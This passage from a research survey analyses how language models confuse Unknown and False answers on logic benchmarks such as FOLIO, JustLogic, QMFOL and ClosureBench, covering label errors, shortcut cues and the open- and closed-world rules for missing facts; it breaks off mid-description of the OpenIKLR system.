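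Brunello and colleagues checked the whole validation set by hand for such mistakes and judged 117 of its 275 entries, or 42.5%, to have incorrect formulas. An entry is either a single conclusion or a complete story of about six sentences, and one faulty sentence makes the whole story count as incorrect, so the share of faulty sentences is lower, perhaps 18%. If the training set is similar, many items in the formula experiment had premises that differed from the ones the writers intended, so the experiment is only a rough test of wording.

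### Could the labels be wrong?

A model that answers False to an item labelled Uncertain may be right, because some of the labels are wrong. Brunello and colleagues corrected 17 of the 202 labels in the validation set (8.4%). They also ran the theorem prover Z3 on the original formulas, and its results differed from the published labels 18% of the time, although Schoelkopf and colleagues had checked the labels with their own prover. Most of these mismatches came from errors in the formulas, and some came from background knowledge that the writers relied on but never stated.

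The training set has errors as well. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) lists seven training items with faulty annotations. One has an incorrect formula for its fourth premise, which may have led to the wrong label.

If 8.4% of the 1,001 items have wrong labels, that is about 84 items, or 420 answers over five runs. GPT-4o gave 419 False answers to Uncertain items. Label errors could explain all of them only if every mislabelled item was marked Uncertain but should be False, and GPT-4o answered False to it in all five runs. If the errors are instead spread evenly, they affect about 27 of the 324 Uncertain items. Even if all 27 should be False, GPT-4o's unknown-to-false rate would fall only from 26% to about 19%.

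The known examples give no reason to think that the errors are concentrated among the Uncertain items. Pei, Du and Jin (2025), in *FoVer*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate stories into code for a theorem prover, and examined a case where both translations led to True but the gold label was False. The conclusion had the form "if A, then B", and the premises made both A and B false. In first-order logic, such a statement is true whenever A is false, so the label was wrong. Correcting it would not change the figures for Uncertain, because the item was labelled False and should have been labelled True.

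Another example from Pei and colleagues affects the opposite error, answering Unknown too often. The formulas for one training story state that Lily is a customer, but the English version omits this fact, and the gold label depends on it. A model that reads only the English could correctly answer Uncertain and still be marked wrong. Missing premises like this make the error look more common than it is.

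### Knowledge from outside the story

FOLIO's stories are realistic, so a model may judge a conclusion by facts from its training. GPT-4 may have done this when it answered "false" to the statement that platypuses are reptiles.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JustLogic*, tested whether knowledge helps models on FOLIO by giving GPT-4 the conclusions without the premises. It chose the right label for 40.0% of the items, against 33.3% for random guessing. When they removed an instruction saying that the labels were equally common, the gap from random guessing grew from 6.7 to 9.6 points. They conclude that knowledge does help, and suggest that writers tend to make a conclusion's label agree with reality.

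The effect is smaller than it looks because FOLIO's labels are not equally common. A program that always answered True would score 38.5% on the test set, almost as high as GPT-4's score.

But a low score on this test doesn't rule out a strong influence of knowledge on Uncertain items. A model that knew whether every conclusion was true in reality, and always answered accordingly, would get every Uncertain item wrong because it would never give that label. If reality agreed with the gold label on 59% of the settled items, the model's total score would be about 40%, the same as GPT-4's. The test measures how often knowledge leads to the right label, so it doesn't show how often knowledge causes the errors that matter here.

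Schoelkopf and colleagues reviewed GPT-4's wrong answers. They attributed about 5% to shortcuts based on common sense and another 5% to complicated sentences. In about 65%, GPT-4 couldn't build an accurate chain of reasoning for a complex problem, and in 25% it made an invalid step. They reviewed all three labels together, so common sense could still cause a larger share of the errors on Uncertain items.

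### When a proof fails

If most errors come from faulty reasoning, models might answer False whenever they can't find a proof. The items whose correct answer is True can test this, because a proof exists for each of them. A model that answered False after every failed search would answer False rather than Unknown on most of the True items it got wrong.

GPT-4o missed gold-True items 272 times, answering Uncertain 147 times and False 125 times. Llama-3 70B answered Uncertain 161 times and False 101 times, and Qwen-2.5 14B answered Uncertain 239 times and False 132 times. When these models found no proof, they often chose Uncertain, the label meant for that situation.

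Four models (GPT-3.5, Ministral 8B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Llama-3.2 1B) answered False more often than Uncertain when they missed a True item. They also recognized the fewest Uncertain items. They rarely answered Uncertain to anything, so their False answers may reflect a tendency to avoid that label more than a rule of answering False when facts are missing.

In one of its errors, GPT-4 answered Unknown when the correct answer was False, presumably because it missed part of a chain of inferences. In the story, employees who are good at time management are efficient, efficient employees perform better than others, and those who perform better have more opportunities for promotion. James doesn't have more opportunities, so he doesn't perform better, isn't efficient, and isn't good at time management. The conclusion that he exercises every week and is good at time management is therefore False.

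GPT-4o's 419 False answers on Uncertain items therefore need further explanation. Its answers on the True items suggest that if it had only failed to find a proof, it would have answered Uncertain at least as often as False. On many Uncertain items it may have found what looked like an argument for False, such as the inference about the moth's antennae or the second half of the reasoning about Bonnie. The counts fit this explanation, but only the models' written reasoning could confirm it.

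### Newer models on the same stories

GPT-4o's errors look very different from those that Huang and colleagues found in GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely called an Uncertain item false but often called a settled item unknown. In Karia and colleagues' formula version, the closest match to Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o called 22% of the Uncertain items false and only 13% of the settled items unknown.

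The prompts also differed, so these figures don't show how much the models had changed. Karia and colleagues asked for written reasoning, which Huang and colleagues didn't allow. A model that can't write out its steps may miss more proofs and answer Unknown as a result.

GPT-5's low unknown-to-false rate in Kim and colleagues' experiment isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's either, because GPT-5 had to produce a Lean proof, which would have ruled out many of the informal arguments GPT-4o could use. Running Karia and colleagues' prompt on a current model would give a much fairer comparison between the generations.

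## JustLogic and the opposite error

On FOLIO, GPT-4o called 26% of the Uncertain items false and answered Uncertain on 8% of the settled ones. On JustLogic, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues generated by computer, it made the opposite error more often, answering Uncertain on about 35% of the settled items and calling at most 7% of the Uncertain ones false.

### Arguments from seven forms

JustLogic uses propositional logic, whose smallest units are whole sentences. Every argument combines some of the seven forms below, where → means "if … then" and ∨ means "or":

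| Form | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | p → q; p | q |
| Modus tollens | p → q; ¬q | ¬p |
| Hypothetical syllogism | p → q; q → r | p → r |
| Disjunctive syllogism | p ∨ q; ¬p | q |
| Reductio ad absurdum | p → q; p → ¬q | ¬p |
| Constructive dilemma | p ∨ q; p → r; q → s | r ∨ s |
| Disjunction elimination | p ∨ q; p → r; q → r | r |

A program picks a conclusion and an argument form that yields it. It can then add forms that prove some of the premises, for a total of one to seven forms per argument. It replaces the letters with sentences drawn at random from a collection of about a million general statements, and wraps them in stock phrases such as "It is a fact that". The sentences in an argument usually have nothing to do with one another, so knowledge of the world helps little.

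One True item, slightly reworded, has these premises:

- Either relics are artifacts or dogs are capable of barking.
- If relics are artifacts, then fertilizers contain phosphorus.
- If dogs are capable of barking, then fertilizers contain phosphorus.

The statement to judge is "Fertilizers contain phosphorus". It is true whichever half of the first premise holds, by disjunction elimination.

The program makes a False item by using the negation of the conclusion as the statement to be judged. In one example, the premises have the forms a, a → ¬b and b ∨ c, where c is "Japan is in Asia". Modus ponens gives ¬b, and disjunctive syllogism then gives c. The premises therefore contradict the statement "It is not true that Japan is in Asia".

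For an Uncertain item, the program looks up another sentence on the same topic as the conclusion, one that the argument never uses. With the fertilizer premises, this might be "Fertilizers are sold in bags". Since the sentence appears nowhere in the premises, they can all hold whether it is true or false. Neither the sentence nor its negation follows, so the answer is Uncertain. Reaching this answer takes no search through the rules, unlike answering the questions about Erin in ProofWriter or Bonnie in FOLIO.

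Wrong labels are much less of a problem on JustLogic than on FOLIO. Chen and colleagues checked all 7,000 items by computer, and the results matched the labels on 99.6% of them.

### Best on Uncertain, worse on everything else

Chen and colleagues gave the models three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning and instructed them to ignore prior knowledge. The prompt defined Uncertain as the answer when the premises neither support nor contradict the statement. The table gives accuracy for each gold label and the share of all items that each model labeled Uncertain. The rates in the last column follow from the published figures.

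| Model | True | False | Uncertain | Labeled Uncertain | Over-answers Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 83.2% | 95.6% | 43.0% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.5% | 74.9% | 93.7% | 45.4% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 69.3% | 95.5% | 43.4% | 20% |
| OpenAI o1 | 63.0% | 63.6% | 95.2% | 50.0% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 56.7% | 45.1% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 35% |
| Llama-3 70B | 54.9% | 40.1% | 96.2% | 56.3% | 35% |
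| OpenAI o1-mini | 48.4% | 46.5% | 93.6% | 59.1% | 43% |
| Qwen 14B (R1 Distill) | 49.2% | 46.5% | 91.8% | 54.9% | 38% |
| Llama-3 8B | 58.1% | 46.6% | 67.8% | 35.0% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 32.7% | 94.3% | 67.7% | 53% |

Every model did best on Uncertain items. GPT-4o-mini labeled two-thirds of the items Uncertain, though only 35% of the full test set has that label. Apart from Llama-3 8B, no model got more than about 8% of the Uncertain items wrong, so their unknown-to-false rates could be no higher than that.

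Llama-3 8B is also an exception to the tendency of weaker models to answer Uncertain more often. It answered Uncertain about as often as that was the correct answer, but many of those answers were on items where a different answer was correct. The results for o1 are less certain than the others because Chen and colleagues ran it on only 70 items. They ran DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini and the Qwen model on 350 items, and the rest on 1,050.

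The wording of the prompt may have contributed. The answer was defined as True if the premises "lead to" the statement and False if they "directly contradict" it. A model could take "directly" to exclude a contradiction that takes several steps to find, and answer Uncertain instead. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o also missed 43% of the True items.

Chen and colleagues also gave seven questions each to 18 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Their average accuracy was 73.0%, with individual scores from 43% to 100%. They were right on 67.9% of the settled items, which implies a little over 80% on the Uncertain ones. People therefore also did better on Uncertain items, though by a smaller margin than most of the models. There were only 126 answers, so the true average could be from about 65% to 80%.

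### Recognizing Uncertain without reasoning

A program that does no reasoning can find most of the Uncertain items, because the sentence being tested occurs in the premises only for True and False items. The longest run of words shared by the statement and the premises averages about 10 words for True and False items and 2.5 for Uncertain ones.

Chen and colleagues wrote a rule that answers Uncertain if the statement doesn't occur in the premises, and otherwise uses the negative phrases to choose between True and False. It was right on 71.8% of the test items. When they let it use the program's record of which sentence was which, its accuracy rose to 79.6%, higher than that of seven of the ten models.

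The statement's wording is a separate clue to the answer. The program wraps nearly all True and False statements in a stock phrase, such as "The claim that … holds true", but only 38% of the Uncertain ones. A rule that looks for such phrases without reading the premises can tell Uncertain items from the others 84.6% of the time. Choosing Uncertain statements from sentences in the premises would remove the first clue but not this one.

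Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much the models gained from the shortcut by rescoring them on the items that the rule gets wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 65.6% to 55.1% and GPT-5.5's from 88.8% to 83.2%, while people's rose to 77.8%. They conclude that the shortcut especially inflates the scores of weaker models. But more than four-fifths of those items are True or False, so any model that over-answers Unknown would lose accuracy on them, whether or not it had used the shortcut. GPT-4o did slightly better on them than on True and False items in general, where it scored 51.0%.

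The shortcut weakens the evidence that models rarely call unknown statements false. An unrelated sentence about fertilizer gives a model little reason to answer False, just as random passages made missing evidence easy for DeBERTa to recognize. In another test, Chen and colleagues paired each statement with the premises of a different item, and GPT-4o-mini answered Uncertain on all 1,050. The model can clearly recognize that irrelevant premises don't settle a statement, but the result is little evidence of how it handles premises that come close to settling one.

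However, the shortcut can't explain why models answer Uncertain too often. On a settled item, the statement appears in the premises, so a model relying on shared words would avoid Uncertain. GPT-4o still answered Uncertain about 240 times on the 683 settled items.

### The errors of HexLogicAgent

Models can't use the same shortcut on ProofWriter, because its Unknown statements are about the people and properties in the premises. Results on ProofWriter can be the reverse of those on JustLogic. *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters did best on ProofWriter's False items and worst on its Unknown ones.

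*Semiotic logical hexagon theory for LLM logical reasoning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes errors on ProofWriter, FOLIO and two other three-way datasets. The errors come from the paper's own framework, HexLogicAgent, not from a model answering directly. HexLogicAgent has DeepSeek-V3.2 translate the premises into logic and try to prove both the statement and its negation. It returns Unknown if it can prove neither, or if its later checks can't resolve a conflict between the two results.

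The errors divide as follows, as percentages of all errors:

| Gold label | Answered True | Answered False | Answered Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | – | 5.8% | 36.0% |
| False | 5.4% | – | 28.4% |
| Unknown | 9.0% | 15.5% | – |

Answering Unknown when the correct label is True or False accounts for 64.4% of the errors, and answering True or False when the correct label is Unknown accounts for 24.5%. But True and False items together normally outnumber Unknown ones, so there are more chances to make the first error. Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of items with each label. If the three labels were equally common, the first error was about 1.3 times as likely on a True or False item as the second was on an Unknown item.

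On ProofWriter alone, the correction reverses the result. Over-answering made up 59.3% of the errors, and wrong answers on Unknown items made up the other 40.7%. With equal numbers of each label, as in the ProofWriter test that Jiang and colleagues used, an Unknown item was about 1.4 times as likely as a settled one to produce one of these errors.

FOLIO's validation set has about twice as many settled items as Uncertain ones. Over-answering made up 67.4% of HexLogicAgent's errors on this set. Even if all its other errors were on Uncertain items, its rate of over-answering would still be slightly higher than its error rate on those items.

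When the framework got an Unknown item wrong, it answered False 1.7 times as often as True. The percentages don't separate plain statements from negated ones, so they can't show whether the skew toward False comes from a closed-world rule.

### Unknowns made from the premises

*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset whose Unknown statements use the same properties as the premises and need closer reading. Some leave an "or" unresolved. If every student is enrolled, and every enrolled student attends lectures or seminars, it is Unknown whether every student attends lectures. The others reverse a rule. If we know only that every enrolled student attends lectures or seminars, and that every student attends lectures, we can't tell whether every student is enrolled.

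The dataset has 960 items for each label. Its rules form chains of 5 to 20 steps, often with irrelevant rules mixed in. A language model turned the formulas into English, and Zheng and colleagues kept only items that still had the right label when a model translated them back and a theorem prover checked them. They tested six models, two of them with reasoning both on and off:

| Model | True, answered Unknown | False, answered Unknown | Unknown, answered True | Unknown, answered False |
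|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 22.2% | 27.1% | 14.4% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.9% | 13.0% | 7.0% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 12.6% | 25.4% | 11.7% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 0.6% | 4.5% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 22.7% | 87.7% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 0.6% | 5.7% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.9% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 14.4% |

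Zheng and colleagues describe the errors on Unknown items as roughly balanced between True and False. The average rates over the eight rows are 7.5% for True and 7.2% for False, but several models gave one wrong answer much more often than the other. Qwen3.5-27B answered True nearly eight times as often as False, while DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning enabled answered False nearly twice as often as True.

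The pattern seen in JustLogic mostly disappears here. Only GPT-5.4 with reasoning off did better on Unknown items than on both True and False items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 25% of the Unknown items wrong but answered Unknown on only 16% of the settled items, those whose correct answer is True or False. For GPT-5.4, with reasoning on or off, answering Unknown on settled items is still the larger problem, and most of these errors are on False items.

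The form of the dataset's False items may be part of the reason. Each is the negation of a conditional that follows from the premises, so it is typically a statement that something has certain properties and lacks others. One example is the statement that some animal builds nests, has webbed feet and has no stripes. The premises rule this out, but GPT-5.4 with reasoning on answered Unknown. It noted that the premises didn't establish that such an animal exists, then wrongly concluded that they didn't rule one out either. It answered correctly when Zheng and colleagues added five irrelevant rules to the same problem.

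Background knowledge causes some of the errors on Unknown items. In one problem, the premises imply that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the statement is that no natural number is a Mersenne number. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning enabled answered True because it used the fact that Mersenne numbers are odd, which is not in the premises. Its overall accuracy was 78% on problems about mathematics and at least 93% on each of the other three topics, whose problems use the same logical structures.

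### Unfinished proofs

An answer of Unknown can mean that the premises don't settle whether a statement is true or false, or that the model hasn't worked it out. Huang and colleagues call an Unknown answer "epistemic" when the premises do settle the statement, because the answer reflects the model's own uncertainty.

This error can come from correctly applying the open-world rule to an incomplete search. Suppose a model finds a proof for a share q of the settled items, and accepts a faulty proof on a share e of the Unknown ones. If it answers Unknown whenever it finds no proof, and makes no other errors, then:

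- Rate of over-answering Unknown = 1 − q
- Recall on Unknown = 1 − e

A cautious but weak reasoner has a low q and a low e, so it recognizes nearly every Unknown item but also answers Unknown on many settled ones. On JustLogic, Llama-3 70B and GPT-5.5 both had a recall of about 96% on Unknown items. But Llama-3 70B wrongly answered Unknown on 35% of the settled items and GPT-5.5 on 15%, so they may have differed mainly in how many proofs they could complete.

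A closed-world reasoner would answer False after a failed search. GPT-5.5 seems to have almost never done this. It missed 102 settled items on JustLogic, and the published percentages imply that it answered Uncertain on about 100 of them. GPT-4o missed 335 and answered Uncertain on about 240. Some of its other roughly 95 wrong answers could have come from a closed-world rule, but others must have been False items that it called True.

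A search has more chances to fail when the argument is longer. OpenAI o1 answered Uncertain on nine of its ten JustLogic items with seven argument forms, and it often wrote shorter responses to the longest arguments than to medium-length ones. It seems more likely to have stopped searching early than to have run out of space, though ten items is a very small sample.

In one QMFOL problem, the premises include a rule that perishable food served hot is not sour, and other rules imply that all food is perishable, so no food served hot is sour. Qwen3-32B answered correctly when the problem contained no irrelevant rules. After Zheng and colleagues added 15 irrelevant rules, the model failed to work out that all food is perishable. It reasoned that non-perishable food might be sour and answered Unknown, which would have been correct if non-perishable food could exist.

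Misreading a premise can also keep a model from completing a proof. One JustLogic premise says that some people "mistakenly believe" that most roses grow fairly rapidly, which means that most roses don't. GPT-4o read the premise as being only about people's beliefs, and concluded that it didn't have enough information to reject the claim about roses. LINC lost premises when translating them, which also prevented proofs.

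If unfinished proofs cause models to over-answer Unknown, more reasoning should reduce it. Turning reasoning on cut the over-answering rate on QMFOL from 55% to 3% for GPT-5.4 and from 19% to 3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.4's recall on Unknown items also rose, from 92% to 99%, so it wasn't just answering Unknown less often. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of answering False to Unknown items hardly changed, falling from 11.8% to 10.7%, so those errors must have a cause other than unfinished proofs.

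Kim and colleagues instructed GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to answer Uncertain if they could prove neither the statement nor its negation. Besides FOLIO, they used 100 problems from Multi-LogiEval, where the correct answer is always yes or no. Both models answered Uncertain about 27% of the time. Over three runs, GPT-5 answered Uncertain about 79 times and gave only 4 wrong yes-or-no answers. Some of the questions were ambiguous, so not every Uncertain was a failure of reasoning. A model could also derive the negation of a False item and still answer Unknown, so a wrong Unknown doesn't always mean the model failed to find a proof.

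## ClosureBench, where only the rule for missing facts changes

A model may answer False to a statement that its premises leave open because of a faulty proof, a stray "not", outside knowledge or the wrong rule about missing facts. ClosureBench isolates the last cause by changing only the rule and keeping the facts and question the same. Belardinelli and colleagues built 320 scenarios and posed each one under an open-world, a closed-world and a local closed-world rule, for a total of 960 items. The prompt states the rule in full, so the model doesn't have to infer which one applies.

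### May Service F deploy?

One scenario is about a piece of software called Service F, and whether its owners may deploy it to production, meaning put it into live use. Slightly shortened, it reads:

- Fact: Service F passed unit tests.
- Rule: If a service passed unit tests and has deployment approval, then it may deploy to production.
- Statement to judge: Service F may deploy to production.

Nothing in the prompt says whether Service F has deployment approval, so the rule about deployment doesn't apply. The correct answer then depends on how the prompt tells the model to treat missing facts:

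| Rule for missing facts | Kinds of fact declared complete | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open-world | None | Unknown |
| Closed-world | All five kinds in the scenario | False |
| Local closed-world | Deployment approvals and permissions to deploy | False |

A program assigns the labels in this order:

1. Apply the scenario's rules to the stated facts until nothing new follows. If the statement is now among the facts, label it True.
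2. Otherwise, if the prompt explicitly denies the statement, label it False.
3. Otherwise, the fact is missing. Label it Unknown under the open-world rule and False under the closed-world rule. Under the local rule, label it False if the prompt declares that kind of fact complete, and Unknown if not.

Under the local rule, the label depends on whether the list includes the kind of fact in the statement itself. Suppose the prompt declared only deployment approvals complete. It would follow that Service F has no approval, but not that it lacks permission to deploy, because the scenario gives one way of getting permission and doesn't exclude others. The label would be Unknown, even though many people would read approval as a requirement and answer no.

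ClosureBench's program, like ProofWriter's, applies rules only from condition to conclusion. But ClosureBench's prompt explains this procedure, so a strong reasoner is less likely to lose marks for finding a proof that the program missed.

### Core switch accuracy

In 128 of the 320 scenarios, the rule for missing facts doesn't affect the correct answer. The statement follows from the facts in 64 of them, and the prompt contains its negation in the other 64. In the remaining 192, the core scenarios, the fact is missing and the correct answer depends on the rule.

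Core switch accuracy is the share of core scenarios in which a model gets all three versions right. For Service F, the model has to answer Unknown, False and False. A program that tossed a coin between False and Unknown would get all three right in 12.5% of scenarios.

Overall accuracy is much easier to earn. The published percentages imply that under the local rule, False is correct for 96 of the core items and Unknown for the other 96. Three simple policies would therefore get these numbers of items right:

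| Policy for missing facts | Open-world core items (192) | Closed-world core items (192) | Local core items (192) | Other items (384) | Overall accuracy | Core switch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Unknown | 192 | 0 | 96 | 384 | 70% | 0% |
| Always False | 0 | 192 | 96 | 384 | 70% | 0% |
| Follow the open and closed rules, but treat the local rule as closed | 192 | 192 | 96 | 384 | 90% | 50% |

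The first two policies ignore the stated rule and still reach 70%. Belardinelli and colleagues mention a baseline with 90% overall accuracy and 0% core switch accuracy, but that combination is impossible. Core switch accuracy of 0% requires at least one error in each of the 192 core scenarios, which limits overall accuracy to 80%. The 90% figure may come from a policy like the third one, whose core switch accuracy is 50%.

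### Six models, three rules

The six models date from 2025 and 2026, and none comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These are their average scores over three runs. The last two columns cover only the core items under the local rule:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Core switch accuracy | Correct when the answer is False | Correct when the answer is Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.18% | 18.23% | 4.51% | 52.43% |
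| Mistral Small | 80.38% | 27.60% | 31.60% | 31.25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.31% | 68.75% | 49.65% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.61% | 77.43% | 62.15% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.59% | 78.47% | 56.95% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.86% | 99.31% | 99.65% | 100% |

Scout's overall accuracy is barely higher than that of a program that always gives the same answer for a missing fact. Maverick gets almost everything right, which suggests that the items are clear and the labels are correct.

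The two DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium never treated a missing fact as false when the local rule left that kind of fact open. All their errors under that rule were on items whose correct answer was False, and they typically answered Unknown instead. Answering Unknown on these items accounted for about 41 of the 42 errors Mistral Medium made in an average run. The models made this mistake even though the prompt specified that a missing fact of a complete kind is false, even without an explicit denial.

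The models also leaned towards Unknown under the simpler rules. Their accuracy was never below 87% under the open-world rule, but fell as low as 69% under the closed-world rule. Even if every error in the lowest open-world result was a False answer to an Unknown item, the model would have answered False to only about 21% of Unknown items. With clear instructions, these models were more likely to answer Unknown when the correct answer was False than the reverse.

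Mistral Small and Scout made both errors under the local rule. Mistral Small got about 31% of these items right and Scout about 28%, whereas guessing randomly between False and Unknown would get half right. Either the models often answered True, which the published figures don't show separately, or something in the items led them to the wrong answer.

### Larger and smaller models

In all three families, the larger model had the higher core switch accuracy. The difference was 81 points between Scout and Maverick, 51 points between the Mistral models and 9 points between the DeepSeek models.

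The scores above come from temperature 0, where a model picks the most likely next word. At temperature 1, where the choice is more random, Flash scored 59.20% and Pro 61.11%, so the DeepSeek gap almost disappeared. The other two gaps stayed about the same.

Size may not fully explain the Llama gap either. Maverick is larger overall because it has 128 groups of parameters, called experts, while Scout has 16. But both models use 17 billion parameters at a time, so Maverick doesn't do much more computation per word. The two may also differ in their training.

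### When an answer leads to an action

Belardinelli and colleagues built three extensions to test whether the same errors affect tasks that are closer to the work of an AI agent. The table shows how often each model made four kinds of error, as a percentage of the cases in which it could have made them:

| Model | Needless request for information | Incomplete source treated as complete | Complete source treated as incomplete | Valid False dropped after an update |
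|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.60% | 2.73% | 71.07% | 97.33% |
| Mistral Small | 39.00% | 8.48% | 77.04% | 78.67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21.07% | 29.70% | 4.72% | 18.00% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.76% | 0% | 14.47% | 4.00% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 23.38% | 0% | 28.62% | 33.33% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 3.46% | 0% |

The first extension, Ask/Act, replaces True, False and Unknown with approving a request, denying it and asking for more information. Under the closed-world rule, the model should refuse to deploy Service F because the record shows no approval. If it treats the missing approval as unknown, it will ask somebody a question it could have answered from the record. Five of the six models asked for more information in more than a fifth of the cases where they should have refused because a fact was missing.

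In SourceScope, the second extension, the facts come from two sources. Source A is complete for certain kinds of fact, while Source B is always partial. The model has to judge the statement, name the source it relied on and say how it treated the missing fact. Mistral Medium judged 91.58% of the statements correctly but got all three parts right only 79.26% of the time, so it sometimes reached the correct answer for the wrong reason.

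DeepSeek Flash's main error reversed when the test used two sources. In the original test, it answered Unknown too often and never treated an open kind of fact as closed under the local rule. With two sources, it treated the incomplete source as complete in 29.70% of the relevant cases, but treated the complete source as incomplete in only 4.72%. We therefore can't describe a model as generally closed-world or open-world from one test format.

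The third extension, ClosureShift, changes the rule during a conversation. At first, no kind of fact is complete, so the correct answer is Unknown. Then every kind becomes complete, and the correct answer changes to False. Finally, the model receives a shorter list of complete kinds. The answer should stay False in the 50 conversations where this list still covers the statement and return to Unknown in the other 50.

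Nearly all the models changed their answers when they should have, but several also changed answers that should have stayed the same. Scout went back to Unknown in almost every conversation, whether or not the new list covered the statement. Always doing so would get exactly half of the conversations right, which was Scout's score. Its answers may have depended on the list getting shorter rather than on what was still on it.

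The scenarios come from templates in eight fields, including hospital access, library services and finance, so the wording varies little. The extensions describe tools and sources but don't involve using them. All the statements are positive, like "Anne is tall", so a False answer can't show whether a model is applying the closed-world rule or rejecting anything unsupported.

A larger limitation is that every prompt specifies which kinds of fact are listed in full. Outside a benchmark, a reader usually has to work this out from the source.

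### Master index or highlights digest?

In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) tested models on this harder problem. One of their questions is whether an invented conference, MLConf 2025, published a paper whose title contains "structured prompt plans". The model sees three titles, none containing the phrase. In one version, the titles come from the master index of the proceedings, so the correct answer is no. In the other, they come from a highlights digest, which leaves out most papers, so the correct answer is Unknown.

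An absence justifies a no only if the source is complete and covers everything the question asks about. Writing S(q) for the scope of the question and S(E) for the scope of the evidence, the condition is:

answer no if the evidence is complete for S(E) and S(q) ⊆ S(E); otherwise answer Unknown

The second part matters because a source can be complete but cover the wrong thing. For example, a full index of a conference's main track doesn't show whether a paper appeared in another track.

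The computer-generated part of the test has 2,500 pairs like this one. The two versions in each pair have the same question and facts, and only the description of the source changes. The source in the Unknown version is partial in half of the pairs and complete but too narrow in the other half.

Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models, first without explaining when a no is justified, then with the rule and an instruction to reason step by step:

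| Model | Answered no when Unknown was correct: no rule | Same, with rule and reasoning | Answered Unknown when no was correct: no rule | Same, with rule and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 27.9% | 21.6% | 4.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 7.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 24.8% | 0.9% | 4.9% |

The main pattern in ClosureBench is the opposite. Without the rule, all three models were more likely to treat a missing fact as false when it was unknown than as unknown when it was false. This was still true with the rule and reasoning, though errors on Unknown items were less common.

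The models still had difficulty mainly in recognizing a partial source. When the text stated whether the list was complete, the models with the rule and reasoning got both members right in at least 94.9% of the pairs with a partial source. When only the type of source indicated this, as with the master index and the highlights digest, they got both right in at most 15.1%. They recognized nearly all the complete sources, but Qwen answered Unknown for only 16.0% of the partial ones, Haiku for 22.1% and Gemma for 6.7%.

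Some of these labels are open to argument. In the text, the master index "lists these paper titles", but nothing rules out that it lists others. A strict reader could therefore answer Unknown for the index as well as for the digest. However, the models usually made the opposite mistake, answering no for both, so this ambiguity doesn't explain their errors. Min and colleagues checked a sample of the items by hand but report no test of how people would answer them. Such a test would have shown how obvious the hints are.

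In another version of the test, Min and colleagues asked each model to describe the scope of the question, describe the coverage of the evidence, and then judge whether the evidence covered the question. When the final judgment was wrong, the model had most often made its first mistake in describing the evidence's coverage (50% of Qwen's errors, 45% of Haiku's and 72% of Gemma's).

### Real documents

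The second part of the study uses 533 sets of questions about real conference proceedings and drug labels. For example, one asks whether the warnings section of the label for the drug atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model sees one of three extracts, none of which contains it:

- The full warnings section, for which the answer is no.
- One complete subsection, which leaves the other subsections open, so the answer is Unknown.
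- The label's highlights, which state that they don't include everything, so the answer is again Unknown.

On the conference proceedings, the third kind of extract was a partial list of titles with less obvious signs that it was partial. These are the shares of correct answers with the rule and reasoning:

| Model | Complete list | Complete but too narrow | Partial list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.7% | 99.6% | 66.5% |
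| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 98.1% | 27.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 100% | 93.6% | 3.4% |

Gemma did not treat a complete list of one collection as covering two collections, but it treated almost every partial list as complete. Qwen's results varied greatly with the prompt. When the prompt included the rule but no instruction to reason, Qwen answered Unknown to every question about the proceedings, including those whose correct answer was no.

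ClosureBench and this study have no models in common, so differences between the models could explain some of the contrast, but the tasks also differ. ClosureBench specifies which information is complete, and models typically err by failing to act on that, while in this study they have to judge completeness themselves and typically err by assuming it. DeepSeek Flash made both kinds of error within ClosureBench alone, so a change of task can be enough to change which error is more common.

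### A nail, some iron and a missing premise

Besides answering False or Unknown, a reader can reasonably fill a gap in the premises with background knowledge. Suppose the only premise is that a nail is made of iron, and the question is whether the nail can conduct electricity. The closed-world answer is False and the open-world answer is Unknown, but most people would say yes because they know that iron conducts electricity.

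Mo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World LLM Logical Reasoning*, describe OpenIKLR, a system that deliberately fills such gaps. They call a task closed-world if it supplies every premise the reasoner needs and open-world if it leaves some out. Unlike in standard usage, the terms don't specify whether a missing fact is false or unknown.

Given premises Γ and a conclusion φ that they don't entail, OpenIKLR looks for a small set of true statements Δ that completes the proof:

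Γ ∪ Δ ⊨ φ

For the nail, it works as follows:

1. A language model translates the premise and the question into logic, and a theorem prover finds that the premise doesn't settle the question.
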